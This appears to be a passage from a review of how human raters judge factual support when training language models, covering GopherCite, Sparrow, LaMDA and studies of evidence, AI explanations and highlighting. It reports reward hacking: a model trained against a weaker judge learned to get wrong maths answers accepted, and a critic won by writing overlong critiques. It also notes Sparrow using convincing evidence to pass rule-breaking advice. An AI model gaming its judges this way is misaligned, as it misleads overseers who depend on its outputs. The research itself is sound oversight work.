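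Training could teach debaters to use whatever tactics win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model learned to get wrong answers accepted, and its accuracy began to fall. Adding a critic that argued against each solution largely prevented this and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. In early trials, however, the critic learned to write very long critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a complicated objection.

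## GopherCite and Sparrow: asking whether an answer is plausible and supported

For GopherCite and Sparrow, DeepMind asked raters about support every time they compared answers that came with evidence, whereas WebGPT's raters could skip most of the questions about individual claims. DeepMind trained its reward models on both these support judgments and the raters' preferences. Its raters also had less to check, because they read a short answer and a single passage instead of a paragraph of claims with several references.

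### GopherCite's rating task

DeepMind built GopherCite from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite passed the user's question to Google Search, read the resulting pages, and wrote an answer followed by a quotation from one of them. The software kept the quotation verbatim by blocking any word that did not continue a passage in the source. The model could still pick an irrelevant passage or stop just before a sentence that changed the quotation's meaning.

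The rating screen showed a question and two answers. Each answer appeared in a blue box, like a chat message, next to a grey box with the quotation and the title of its page. Menick and colleagues left out the web address and told raters not to use Google or any other outside source, because they wanted raters to judge only the passage shown. In the instructions, they warned that an answer might be false or a deliberate lie, but told raters to assume that Wikipedia, the stated source of the quotations, was always correct. GopherCite's raters therefore did not have to decide whether each source deserved their trust, as WebGPT's raters did.

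Raters considered two questions about each answer:

1. "Is the answer a plausible reply to the question?"
2. "Is the answer supported by the accompanying evidence?"

Raters then chose the answer they preferred. If only one answer was both plausible and supported, they were instructed to choose it. Otherwise they could use their own judgment, giving some weight to helpfulness, fluent English and shorter quotations. They could also call a tie or say they were unsure. They had to justify their choice in at least seven words.

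This rule is stricter than WebGPT's rough order of priorities. In the stale-bread example, a rater might prefer the friendly answer even after marking its fridge tip as unsupported. Under GopherCite's rule, the rater would have to choose the correct answer if it was plausible and its own quotation supported it. But the rule also makes preference depend on the support judgment, which gives a rater who likes the friendly answer a reason to read its quotation generously. They can't choose that answer over a supported rival without marking it as supported too.

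### Choosing raters who agreed with the researchers

Menick and colleagues used a crowdsourcing platform to recruit raters in the UK who spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. In the first round, 100 of these people rated 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated. To join the permanent pool, a rater had to agree with the researchers on at least 85% of the plausible and supported judgments and on 85% of the preferences, leaving out ties. In that round, 24 people passed. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113, and these raters supplied all the human ratings used for training.

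Because the test had only 20 comparisons, a rater could pass partly by luck. Reaching 85% meant matching 17 of the 20 preferences, and a rater who would agree with the researchers 75% of the time in the long run had about a 23% chance of doing that. Luck helped less with the other judgments, because raters judged two answers in each comparison. Still, the pool probably agreed with the researchers less often on later work than on the test.

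WebGPT's raters agreed with its researchers 74% of the time during ordinary work on the project. GopherCite's 85% was the level of agreement raters needed to join, so the higher figure doesn't show that the DeepMind task was easier or the ratings more reliable. It also measures agreement with the researchers, not accuracy, so if the researchers overlooked an error in a test answer, raters who overlooked it too were more likely to pass.

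Before each new experiment, every rater also judged four easy examples, and the researchers discarded the data of anyone who got more than one wrong. About 85% of raters passed this check. It would catch people who had not understood the task, but not people who missed subtle errors.

### Training on support as well as preference

GopherCite's reward model was trained on 33,242 pairs of answers. Like the raters, it received the quotation but not the rest of the page, so it could not detect when the surrounding text changed the quotation's meaning.

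Menick and colleagues trained it to make two predictions. The first was which answer raters preferred, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The second was a yes-or-no label for each answer: yes if raters had found it both plausible and supported, no if it had failed either test. The final loss was the average of the two:

loss = ½ × preference loss + ½ × support loss

Suppose the rater preferred answer A, and the reward model scored A one point above B. The preference loss is 0.31, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that A passed both tests and B did not, while the model gave A an 80% chance of passing and B a 40% chance. The support loss is −log(0.8) = 0.22 for A and −log(0.6) = 0.51 for B, or 0.37 on average. The final loss is the average of the preference and support losses, 0.34. Training can reduce it by widening the gap between the rewards, making the model's label predictions more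 confident, or both.

How much the second label adds depends on the pair:

| Answers that pass both tests | What the preference records | What the support label adds |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | The answer that passed | Very little, because the rule already decided the winner |
| Both | The more helpful or fluent answer | The losing answer was acceptable too |
| Neither | The less bad answer | The winning answer was unacceptable |

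The last row addresses a weakness of ordinary preference data, which is that the chosen answer may be bad and only better than a worse one. However, the label doesn't show whether an answer failed on plausibility or support. GopherCite's answer about strawberry seeds was supported but implausible, and its date for the pubs running dry was plausible but unsupported. Both answers get the same "no", so the reward model never received a score for factual support alone.

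Raters supplied about five in six of the pairs. The researchers made the other 5,817 from FEVER, a public dataset of claims that people had checked against Wikipedia. For example, they turned the claim "Roman Atwood is a content creator" into the question "Who is Roman Atwood?" and used the claim and its negation as the competing answers. In other pairs the two answers were identical, but one came with the real quotation and the other with random sentences. The researchers rated 50 of the pairs themselves and agreed with the automatic preference 87% of the time.

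These artificial pairs train the reward model to use the evidence, since the two answers are identical and only the evidence differs. They also make it harder to tell how much the model learned from the raters. Menick and colleagues did not compare their reward model with one trained on preferences alone, so the contribution of the support label is unknown.

### How often raters accepted GopherCite's answers

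Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on 115 short factual questions from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries, and on 121 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", the Reddit forum that supplied most of WebGPT's questions. They kept only Reddit questions whose top answer included a link, which favoured questions that a source could settle. The table gives the share of answers that most raters found both plausible and supported, with margins of error between 6 and 8 percentage points.

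| Version of GopherCite | Short factual questions | Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to imitate accepted answers, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning added, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Imitation only, best of 64 answers | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning added, best of several answers | 74.8% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |

The reward model learned to identify answers that raters would accept. Using it to pick the best of 64 answers to each short question raised acceptance from 50.4% to 80.0%, without changing the model that wrote the answers.

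The 80% figure may be slightly too high. The raters who judged answers to the short questions came from the same pool that had supplied the training data, so the system had been trained to satisfy those raters. The researchers also chose how many answers to generate after seeing which number worked best on these test questions. New raters judged the Reddit answers, so only the second problem affects that result.

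GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" if the reward model scored even its best answer below a threshold. With the threshold set so that GopherCite answered 70% of the questions, raters accepted more than 90% of the short answers and more than 80% of the answers to Reddit questions.

The system withheld good answers as well as bad ones when it declined. These percentages imply that it withheld about 35 answers to the 115 short questions, of which raters would have accepted about 20 and rejected about 15. On the Reddit questions, it withheld about 36, of which raters would have accepted about 13 and rejected about 23.

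### Supported answers that were false

Menick and colleagues had raters judge the same answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with and without the supporting quotations. Some raters saw the quotations and judged the answers as usual. Others saw the dataset's list of correct and incorrect answers instead, and judged whether each answer was truthful and informative. An answer counted as informative if it tried to address the question, even if it was wrong.

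Raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both truthful and informative. The second figure was low almost entirely because few answers were truthful (22.4%), as 96.9% were informative. At least 36.9% of all answers (59.3% minus 22.4%) were therefore plausible and supported but untruthful, which is more than three in five of the answers that raters had accepted.

Quoting sources also did not make the system more truthful than Gopher, the model it came from. Without search results, Gopher gave truthful answers 31.0% of the time, but it avoided the question more often, and TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful. On the combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness, Gopher scored 21.2% and GopherCite 22.2%. WebGPT scored much higher for truthfulness, at 75%, but it had also learned to avoid some questions, while DeepMind had trained GopherCite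 always to answer directly.

The Red Bull answer, "wings", passed even though its quotation described an advertisement and the question was about the drink's effects. GopherCite made the same mistake when it answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, quoting a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. A support question has to cover whether the passage is about the real world, as well as whether its words match the answer.

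Raters did reject some answers of this kind. When GopherCite treated a joke article as fact and told a user that the lines on their palm meant "you are a heartless pig", raters marked the answer as neither plausible nor supported. But their comments on answers like "wings" suggest that they knowingly accepted others, and that the 36.9% therefore includes errors they noticed. The figure shows that a "supported" rating is poor evidence that the rater believed the answer.

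Supported falsehoods should be much rarer in everyday use than on TruthfulQA. Menick and colleagues suggested showing raters more of these cases and including more of them in the training data. They also proposed letting the system argue from common sense when it has nothing to quote.

### Sparrow's questions before and after the responses

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to conversations. DeepMind built the chatbot, Sparrow, from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Sparrow could reply directly, or it could write a search query and base its reply on a passage of up to 500 characters from one result. The rater saw that passage beside the reply.

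A system that can choose whether to search needs training on when to do so. A passage from the web helps with "What is the radius of Earth?" but not with "How are you?". For most of the training comparisons, raters therefore saw four possible responses to the same conversation, two with evidence and two without, and worked through these steps:

1. Before seeing any response, say whether the AI should search the internet to support its reply.
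2. For each response with evidence, say whether it is plausible and whether the evidence supports it.
3. For each response without evidence, say whether it is plausible and whether facts from the internet could support it.
4. Choose the best of the four.

That makes ten judgments for one turn of a conversation. The conversation then continued from the chosen response. The wording had changed slightly since GopherCite. A plausible response was now one that "could be true", and evidence supported a response if it "convinces you that the answer is correct".

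The researchers asked about searching first, so they recorded raters' views before a fluent response could change them. Sparrow and the raters agreed about 90% of the time on whether a turn needed evidence. In 7% of cases, raters had wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none, but in about half of those cases they decided after reading the response that evidence would not have been useful. Some of these changes were presumably sensible, because the response contained no facts to check. Others may have happened because raters found the response convincing.

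### Sparrow's auxiliary losses

Sparrow's reward model used a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that handles more than two responses. It gave each response a reward r and predicted the rater's choice from

P(response chosen) = e^(r_chosen) / (sum of e^r over all the responses)

With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first response has a 67% chance of winning. With two responses, the formula is the same as GopherCite's. The researchers also added a response from an unrelated conversation to each comparison to teach the model to penalise irrelevant replies.

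Glaese and colleagues then added two auxiliary losses. One, taken from GopherCite, trained the model to predict whether a response with evidence was both supported and plausible. The other used a button that let raters mark every response as bad. When they pressed it, the model was trained as if they had preferred an imaginary response with a reward of 0, which pushed the rewards of all the real responses below 0. Both losses give the model information about absolute quality that a choice between responses doesn't provide.

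The researchers found that these losses improved the model's predictions of raters' preferences, whereas OpenAI's attempt with WebGPT brought no significant gain. They gave no figures, so it isn't clear how large the improvement was or how much of it came from the support judgments. As with WebGPT, accuracy in predicting preferences doesn't show how well the model recognised factual errors.

Another experiment in the same paper gives clearer evidence for asking raters narrow questions, although it concerned harmful language instead of facts. Raters judged 1,078 conversations against a list of specific rules, such as not offering financial advice, and against one general rule not to make harmful statements. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.53 for the specific rules and 0.37 for the general one.

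Keeping the specific judgments separate also seemed to help the reward model. Given a rule-breaking conversation and a compliant one, a model that predicted violations of each rule identified the rule-breaking one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model that predicted a single overall verdict from the same data. The two models also differed in design, so the separate labels may not explain the whole gap. The result still fits the argument behind WebGPT's interface that people answer a precise question more consistently than a vague one.

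### Sparrow's support, accuracy and trust

When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual response, raters found the response plausible and supported 78% of the time, based on 220 responses. A version of Chinchilla that was prompted but not trained further, and that always searched, scored 61%. However, Sparrow gave evidence in only 84% of the turns where raters thought it necessary. If the other turns count as failures, its score falls to about 66%, much closer to Chinchilla's. This count is harsh, because Sparrow sometimes had good reason to give no evidence, such as when it declined to offer medical advice.

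The 78% also can't be compared directly with GopherCite's 67% on Reddit questions. When Glaese and colleagues ran both systems on those questions using GopherCite's rating procedure, Sparrow scored 54% and GopherCite 59%, eight points lower than in its own paper. Each figure has a margin of about seven points, so chance could explain both the gap between the systems and GopherCite's lower score. In the same comparison, raters preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time even though they did not find them better supported.

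Because a support rating doesn't establish truth, some of the authors checked Sparrow's accuracy themselves. They used 200 conversations in which people asked factual questions, 100 with Sparrow and 100 with prompted Chinchilla without search. They looked up the claims, ignoring any evidence on the screen, and rated each response on a five-point scale from false to true. They rated 63% of Sparrow's responses as true, compared with 44% of Chinchilla's. Sparrow's figure was about 80% when they included responses that were mostly true.

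Glaese and colleagues describe this as a coarse, small-scale check and say it isn't hard to find questions that Sparrow gets wrong. They were judging their own system, and the evidence on the screen would have shown them which responses were Sparrow's. Sparrow differed from the baseline in its training as well as its access to search, so the 19-point gain can't be credited to evidence alone.

After these conversations, participants rated Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy in 69% of cases, compared with 54% for the baseline. Trust and accuracy therefore rose together, but the published averages don't show whether people trusted Sparrow more in the conversations where it was right. Visible evidence may have reassured them whether or not Sparrow was right, much as unrelated citations slightly raised trust in the experiment by Ding and colleagues.

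Evidence could also make a bad response more persuasive. DeepMind gave Sparrow a rule against offering medical advice, but training did not make Sparrow break it less often when people tried to provoke violations. One explanation the researchers offer is that Sparrow often found convincing search results to support what it said on medical and financial topics. A rater checking only for support might approve such a response even though it breaks the rule.

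### LaMDA: asking raters to search for themselves

Google took the opposite approach to outside sources with its chatbot. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) told raters to use a search tool to verify every factual claim in a response and then say whether the response was factually correct. Raters had to answer "No" if any information in the response contradicted the general consensus in the search results, or if the response contained a link that didn't open. For debated claims they could answer "Not sure".

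From these ratings, the researchers calculated groundedness, the share that authoritative sources can support among responses that make claims about the outside world. Three crowdworkers rated each of 784 responses, and the researchers used the majority rating. LaMDA scored 73.2%. It also scored 65% on what the researchers called citation accuracy, which is how often it gave a web address when a claim needed one, whether or not the page supported the claim.

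LaMDA's 73.2% and GopherCite's 80% measure different things. The answer "wings" should fail LaMDA's test, because a search would not confirm that Red Bull has that effect. A true answer with an irrelevant link could pass LaMDA's test but would fail GopherCite's. LaMDA's rating is therefore closer to a judgment of truth, but it depends on how well each rater searches. Menick and colleagues argued that a quotation is faster to check than a link to a whole page. This is plausible, but they published no rating times to confirm it.

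Google also used people's checks differently in training. Crowdworkers looked up doubtful claims in LaMDA's responses and rewrote the responses to match what they found, and the model learned to imitate both the searches and the corrections. This gives the model the correct answer to learn from, while a support rating only marks an answer as having failed. Thoppilan and colleagues also found that crowdworkers writing their own replies made well-supported claims more often when they had the search tools. That result may not extend to judging someone else's reply, which is a different task.

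### How well the raters judged support

Most of these percentages measure how often raters accepted a system's answers. That rate can rise because the answers have improved or because the system has become better at finding quotations that satisfy raters. To measure how well raters judge answers, researchers need answers whose faults they already know.

One part of the GopherCite study comes close. Menick and colleagues took the correct answers to the 115 short questions and showed raters each answer with different passages from a relevant Wikipedia article:

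| Passage shown with the correct answer | Raters found the answer plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| A random sentence | 3.5% |
| The article's first sentence | 19.1% |
| The sentence closest in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% |
| The passage that the dataset's annotators had chosen as evidence | 83.5% |

Acceptance depended heavily on the passage, even though the answer was correct every time. Raters who relied on their own knowledge, or on how reasonable the answer sounded, would have accepted it about equally often in every row. These raters were evidently reading the evidence, which many users in the citation experiments did not do. But a random sentence is easy to reject, and GopherCite learned to choose far more relevant quotations.

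The last row gives a rough false alarm rate. Raters rejected 19 of 115 answers (16.5%) that the dataset's annotators had judged correct and matched with a supporting passage. The true rate was probably lower, because some of those annotations may have been wrong and some answers may have been too terse to seem plausible. The table includes no deliberately false answers, so there is no matching estimate of how many false answers raters would have caught.

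Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that raters "often lack the knowledge or context" to tell whether evidence supports a statement. Sparrow's raters agreed 67% of the time when choosing the best of three responses, excluding ties, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44. The researchers call this agreement fairly low. These figures cover only the choice of the best response. Neither DeepMind paper reports how often raters agreed on whether a passage supported an answer, the judgment the interface was designed to make easier.

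DeepMind could have used the FEVER dataset to test directly whether seeing evidence helps raters judge claims. FEVER contains true and false claims with passages from Wikipedia, and people had already labelled which claims the passages supported and which they refuted. If raters had judged some of these claims with the passages and others without them, DeepMind could have compared error detection and false alarm rates between the two conditions. The researchers instead used the claims to train GopherCite's reward model.

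## Controlled experiments on retrieved passages, explanations and claim lists

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared people who see evidence with people who don't, which DeepMind didn't do. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them false, and varied what appeared beside the claim. The claims came from a dataset whose writers had used Wikipedia to invent statements that would fool other people. One false claim was that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times.

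The researchers divided participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten paragraphs that a search program had retrieved from Wikipedia, averaging 188 words each. Participants had to click to open any paragraph after the first. A third group saw a verdict and a short explanation that ChatGPT had generated from the same paragraphs. A fourth saw two ChatGPT arguments, one for each side, and the fifth saw the paragraphs together with ChatGPT's verdict and explanation. The table shows how often participants judged the claims correctly.

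| Shown with the claim | All claims | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

The two approximate figures are weighted averages of the columns to their right, since ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims.

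Paragraphs and explanations improved overall accuracy by about the same amount, but participants needed 2.53 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and only 1.01 with the explanation. On claims that ChatGPT got wrong, however, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had nothing to read. Accepting an AI's verdict or explanation when it is wrong is called over-reliance. Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT.

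People who read the paragraphs avoided this problem, but it isn't clear that the paragraphs helped them with the same claims. Each figure in the last column comes from about 70 judgments, so the difference between 54% and 49% is three or four judgments. These claims may also have been harder to check. The search found all the necessary sentences for 81.5% of claims, and both ChatGPT and the participants did worse when some were missing.

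Si and colleagues did not report results for true and false claims separately, so we can't calculate an error detection rate or a false alarm rate. An accuracy of 73% could mean that participants caught 73% of false claims and rejected 27% of true ones, or that they caught 56% of false claims and rejected 10% of true ones.

### Better models and two-sided explanations

The explanations came from ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete, so those results are dated. If people responded to a more accurate model's explanations as these participants did, explanations would produce higher overall accuracy than retrieved passages whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. If the model was right 95% of the time, people's accuracy would be 84% with explanations and 78% with passages. But they would still accept about two out of three of the model's wrong verdicts, which are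 the errors a rater most needs to catch.

Better models may also make wrong verdicts harder to spot, because they would presumably contradict themselves less often. When participants rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (40.7% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. For example, one claim stated, in deliberately flowery language, that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then gave the same places of death and burial in its explanation.

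Showing readers arguments for both sides works like a single round of the debates that OpenAI proposed as a remedy for cherry-picking. The paired arguments raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims ChatGPT got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims it got right. Readers had to decide between two confident arguments without seeing the source. For the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, ChatGPT repeated in one argument that Wikipedia put him third and gave his real position, fifth, in the other. ChatGPT sometimes helped participants by accident when it failed to argue for the side it was given. In 26.9% of their comments, participants noted that both arguments had reached the same conclusion. A more capable model might argue for the wrong side more successfully.

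Showing participants the paragraphs along with ChatGPT's explanation did not reliably solve the problem either. They evidently read the paragraphs, since they took 2.7 minutes per claim, and those who overruled a wrong verdict mostly cited them. But on claims ChatGPT got wrong, they were 43% accurate, compared with 54% for participants who saw only the paragraphs. On claims ChatGPT got right, they were eight points more accurate. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the lower accuracy on claims ChatGPT got wrong is a reason to test evidence without a verdict, as Google DeepMind did with its own raters.

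### Links people can open

We can calculate both error rates from an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a fictional AI system's answer, which was wrong half the time. Each participant saw some answers with an explanation, some with three links to web pages, some with both and some with neither. The links were real and relevant, and the researchers asked participants not to search for anything else.

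| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Minutes on a wrong answer | Minutes on a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Links | 31.8% | 26.6% | 1.39 | 1.24 |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% | 1.44 | 1.30 |

The first two columns of figures are the error detection rate and the false alarm rate for whole answers. Explanations made people more willing to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. With links, people rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones, but most of the gain in error detection disappeared when the links came with an explanation.

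Detection was poor in every row partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer. The wrong answers therefore tended to sound more plausible than the right ones.

Participants opened a link in about a quarter of the cases where links were available, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the answer was wrong, those who opened a link rejected it 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People still accepted 63% of the wrong answers after opening a relevant source. Those who opened links also spent about twice as long on the question. Participants chose whether to click, so the more careful ones may have clicked more.

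Suppose people checked 100 answers, of which 10 were wrong, and behaved as they did in this experiment. Adding links without explanations would help them catch one more wrong answer and accept five or six more right ones, but the checking would take about 22 minutes longer.

### Evidence on the same screen

WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow displayed passages on the rating screen, so raters didn't have to open a web page and search it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar layout with 208 crowdworkers. Participants saw a claim, an AI verdict with a certainty score, and two boxes that opened to show the documents behind the verdict. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Participants then decided whether to use the verdict or ask for more research.

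Participants named the documents as their most useful source whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had an explanation, but returned to them when the explanation seemed weak. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this study, reports that explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation, which differs from the results of Si and Kim. Having the documents one click away may have helped, but every group had them, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors the documents helped people catch.

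The design also changed after a small pilot, in which participants had unlimited time to judge whether the claim was true. They often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim. People may therefore need little encouragement to read evidence when it is in front of them and they have time. The researchers had removed the names of the sources so that familiar ones wouldn't sway participants, but participants still tried to guess how reliable the sources were.

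Interface designers also have to decide how much of a document to show. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check details that an AI system had extracted from three articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. Participants received the whole article, the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer, or an AI explanation.

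People given the three paragraphs judged the details about as accurately as people given the whole article, and worked faster. The AI's explanations were also quick to read, but people who relied on them caught fewer errors. The researchers instructed the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so its explanations were probably more misleading than those of an ordinary fact-checking system.

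The researchers found preliminary signs that over-reliance was worse for complex answers. Checking a study's main finding may mean comparing several numbers and deciding what each one measures, while checking where the study took place requires finding only one fact. For one article, the correct answer gave a fall in attacks on nests and a rise in the number of chicks, while the false one gave invented figures for breeding success and sightings of predators. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may need the whole document to check complex answers, which are closer to the paragraphs that raters compare.

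### Highlighted text

Highlighting could reduce reading time by directing people to the relevant words. In *HoT* (2025), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues had AI models mark the key facts in a question and the places where their answers used them. The questions covered arithmetic and reading comprehension, so the highlights didn't point to outside sources. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers, with or without highlights, and had up to two minutes for each. The researchers selected equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

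| Version of the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.2% | 21.2% | 62 |
| Highlighted | 54.8% | 15.5% | 47 |

Highlights saved 15 seconds, but they also made people more likely to accept answers, right or wrong. If only 10% of answers were wrong, overall accuracy would rise from about 78% to 81%, even though people would miss more errors. Nguyen and colleagues likewise estimate that highlights would improve overall accuracy on realistic data. But highlights would be a bad choice for raters whose main task is to catch errors.

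In *GENAUDIT*, Krishna, Wallace and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result when they highlighted possible errors. Their tool compares an AI-written summary with the original document, marks words that the document doesn't support, suggests corrections, and links each sentence of the summary to the relevant evidence. Checkers had three minutes to find the errors in a summary of a news article. They found 62.2% of the incorrect words without the tool and 79.4% with it.

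The two kinds of highlighting had different purposes. In Nguyen's experiment, the model that wrote the answer marked how it had used the facts, which may have made a wrong answer look well grounded. Krishna's tool was a separate model trained to look for mistakes. But its users saw both evidence and suggested corrections, so the 17-point gain can't be attributed to the evidence alone.

Several features of the study probably made the checkers look better than typical raters. Krishna and colleagues chose the four best performers from 23 candidates. They also used an AI model to insert errors into the summaries, because natural errors were too rare to measure reliably. In a separate evaluation on ordinary AI summaries, the tool alone marked only about 40% of the incorrect words. The published results also omit how many correct words the checkers marked as wrong, so we don't know whether false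 alarms rose.

### Splitting answers into claims

The studies above ask people to judge a single claim, answer or summary, whereas raters usually choose between two answers. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, tested an interface meant to make that comparison easier. It uses GPT-4 to split each answer into short statements, each containing one piece of information. The statements appear in two lists, with less relevant ones in paler text. Lines labelled with keywords connect similar statements across the lists. When a rater points at a statement, the interface highlights its counterpart and the original wording. Raters can still read the full answers.

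For the two earlier answers about stale bread, the interface might connect "The fridge speeds this up" with "Store the loaf in the fridge" under the keyword "fridge". A rater who had missed the disagreement while skimming the two paragraphs would now see it, but would still need a passage about starch to tell which answer was right.

The team tested the interface with 160 crowdworkers, who each made five comparisons with it and five with plain text. Accuracy meant agreement with the choices recorded in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of people's judgments about which of two AI responses is more helpful. If the original raters had overlooked a false statement in the response they chose, a participant who noticed it and chose the other response would count as wrong.

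Participants agreed with the recorded choice 66.3% of the time using the lists and 61.6% using plain text, where guessing would give 50%. The difference of 4.7 percentage points was statistically significant. The lists added an average of 18 seconds per comparison, or about six and a half minutes for each additional agreement with the recorded choice. Among participants who were not fully certain of their choices, the gain was 6.4 points. Some participants found the lists distracting for simple questions, and one warned that a rater could analyse the statements without forming an impression of the whole answer.

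The experiment used only ten pairs of answers. The researchers removed questions that required specialised knowledge, very short answers, and pairs that differed greatly in length. These choices made the comparison fairer but excluded many of the cases where raters most need help with facts. In a smaller test with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the connecting lines and 63% without the shading. Each version had only 108 comparisons, so the results don't show which feature mattered.

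This study did not test showing raters outside evidence. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) later compared six feedback interfaces, three of them for language models, and none of the descriptions mentions outside evidence. The list omits WebGPT and GopherCite. An experiment could attach a passage of outside evidence to each statement and measure whether raters choose the more accurate answer more often.

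### Asking about support before preference

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned raters to judge factual support before or after they choose a response, to test whether judging support first changes their preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that the order of items can distort people's ratings and recommends randomising the order to measure the effect.

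Related studies show that the way researchers ask for a judgment can matter, although none varied the order of these two questions. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored answers both one at a time and in pairs. The two sets of scores implied inconsistent preferences in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper suggests that people pay attention to different qualities when they see two answers together. A rater might therefore approve the facts in each answer separately and then choose between the answers on style.

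*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found much closer agreement. The difference between two answers' helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with annotators' stated preferences. Those preferences were averaged across annotators, which can hide individual inconsistencies. Helpfulness is also much closer to overall preference than factual support is, so a high correlation is less surprising.

AI raters can be sensitive to the format too. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), language models scored a description of a new business on ten criteria, and the scores changed depending on whether the researchers asked for all ten together or one at a time. The test used a single description, so it provides little evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere, and none about human raters.

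A direct test would need pairs of answers in which the researchers knew that one contained a false claim. One group of raters would judge support and then choose an answer, another would choose and then judge support, and a third would only choose. All three would see the same evidence. Comparing the first and third groups would show whether judging support first helps raters choose the accurate answer. Comparing the first two would show whether choosing first influences the support rating, as Hosking's experiment with mismatched answers suggests it might.

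### From single claims to whole answers

Explanations probably lead people to accept more errors in whole answers too, since Si, Kim and Irons all found this effect using different tasks and models. It is much less certain that passages would help as much with whole answers, partly because whole answers contain much more to check.

At the 2.53 minutes per claim that Si's participants took, a rater would need about an hour to check two answers with a dozen claims each. WebGPT's raters spent about 10 minutes on a comparison, which would allow 25 seconds for each of the 24 claims if they spent no time weighing the answers. Raters therefore have to decide which claims to check, which Si's participants didn't have to do. They may check the claims that sound doubtful and skip the confident ones, even though Hosking's crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers.

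False claims were also unusually common in these experiments. Half of the claims in Si's study and half of the answers in Kim's were false, a far higher share than OpenAI reports for ChatGPT. Raters who read one accurate claim after another may become less careful, and none of these studies tested this.

The evidence was also more neutral than in many rating systems. Si's search program retrieved passages without regard to whether participants would accept a claim, and Kim's links led to real, mostly accurate pages. WebGPT and GopherCite chose their own passages, so cherry-picking could make those passages less useful to raters than the evidence in these experiments.

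Finally, catching an error affects the training data only if it changes the rater's choice. Suppose one of two answers contains a single false claim, and a rater who notices it always chooses the other answer. If d is the chance of noticing the claim and q is the chance of choosing the accurate answer without noticing, then

P(accurate answer chosen) = d + (1 − d) × q

If the answers are otherwise equally attractive, q is 50%. Raising error detection, d, from 22% to 32%, roughly the effect of links in Kim's experiment, would then raise the chance of choosing the accurate answer by five points, from 61% to 66%. If the false answer read better and q were 35%, the gain would be about 6.5 points. The gain would be smaller if raters noticed the error but preferred the false answer anyway, or if false alarms led them to reject accurate answers.

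## Google DeepMind's experiments with an AI fact-checking assistant for raters

Si's experiment gave a reason to show people evidence without an AI's verdict, but its groups were too small to be conclusive. Jain and colleagues tested the idea at Google DeepMind on sentences from real chatbot answers, using ten versions of the rating screen. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024), who co-led the project, described the arrangement as a sandwich because the AI assistant was better at fact-checking than ordinary raters but worse than expert fact-checkers. The team wanted to know how close the raters and the AI together could get to the experts.

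### The task and the AI checker

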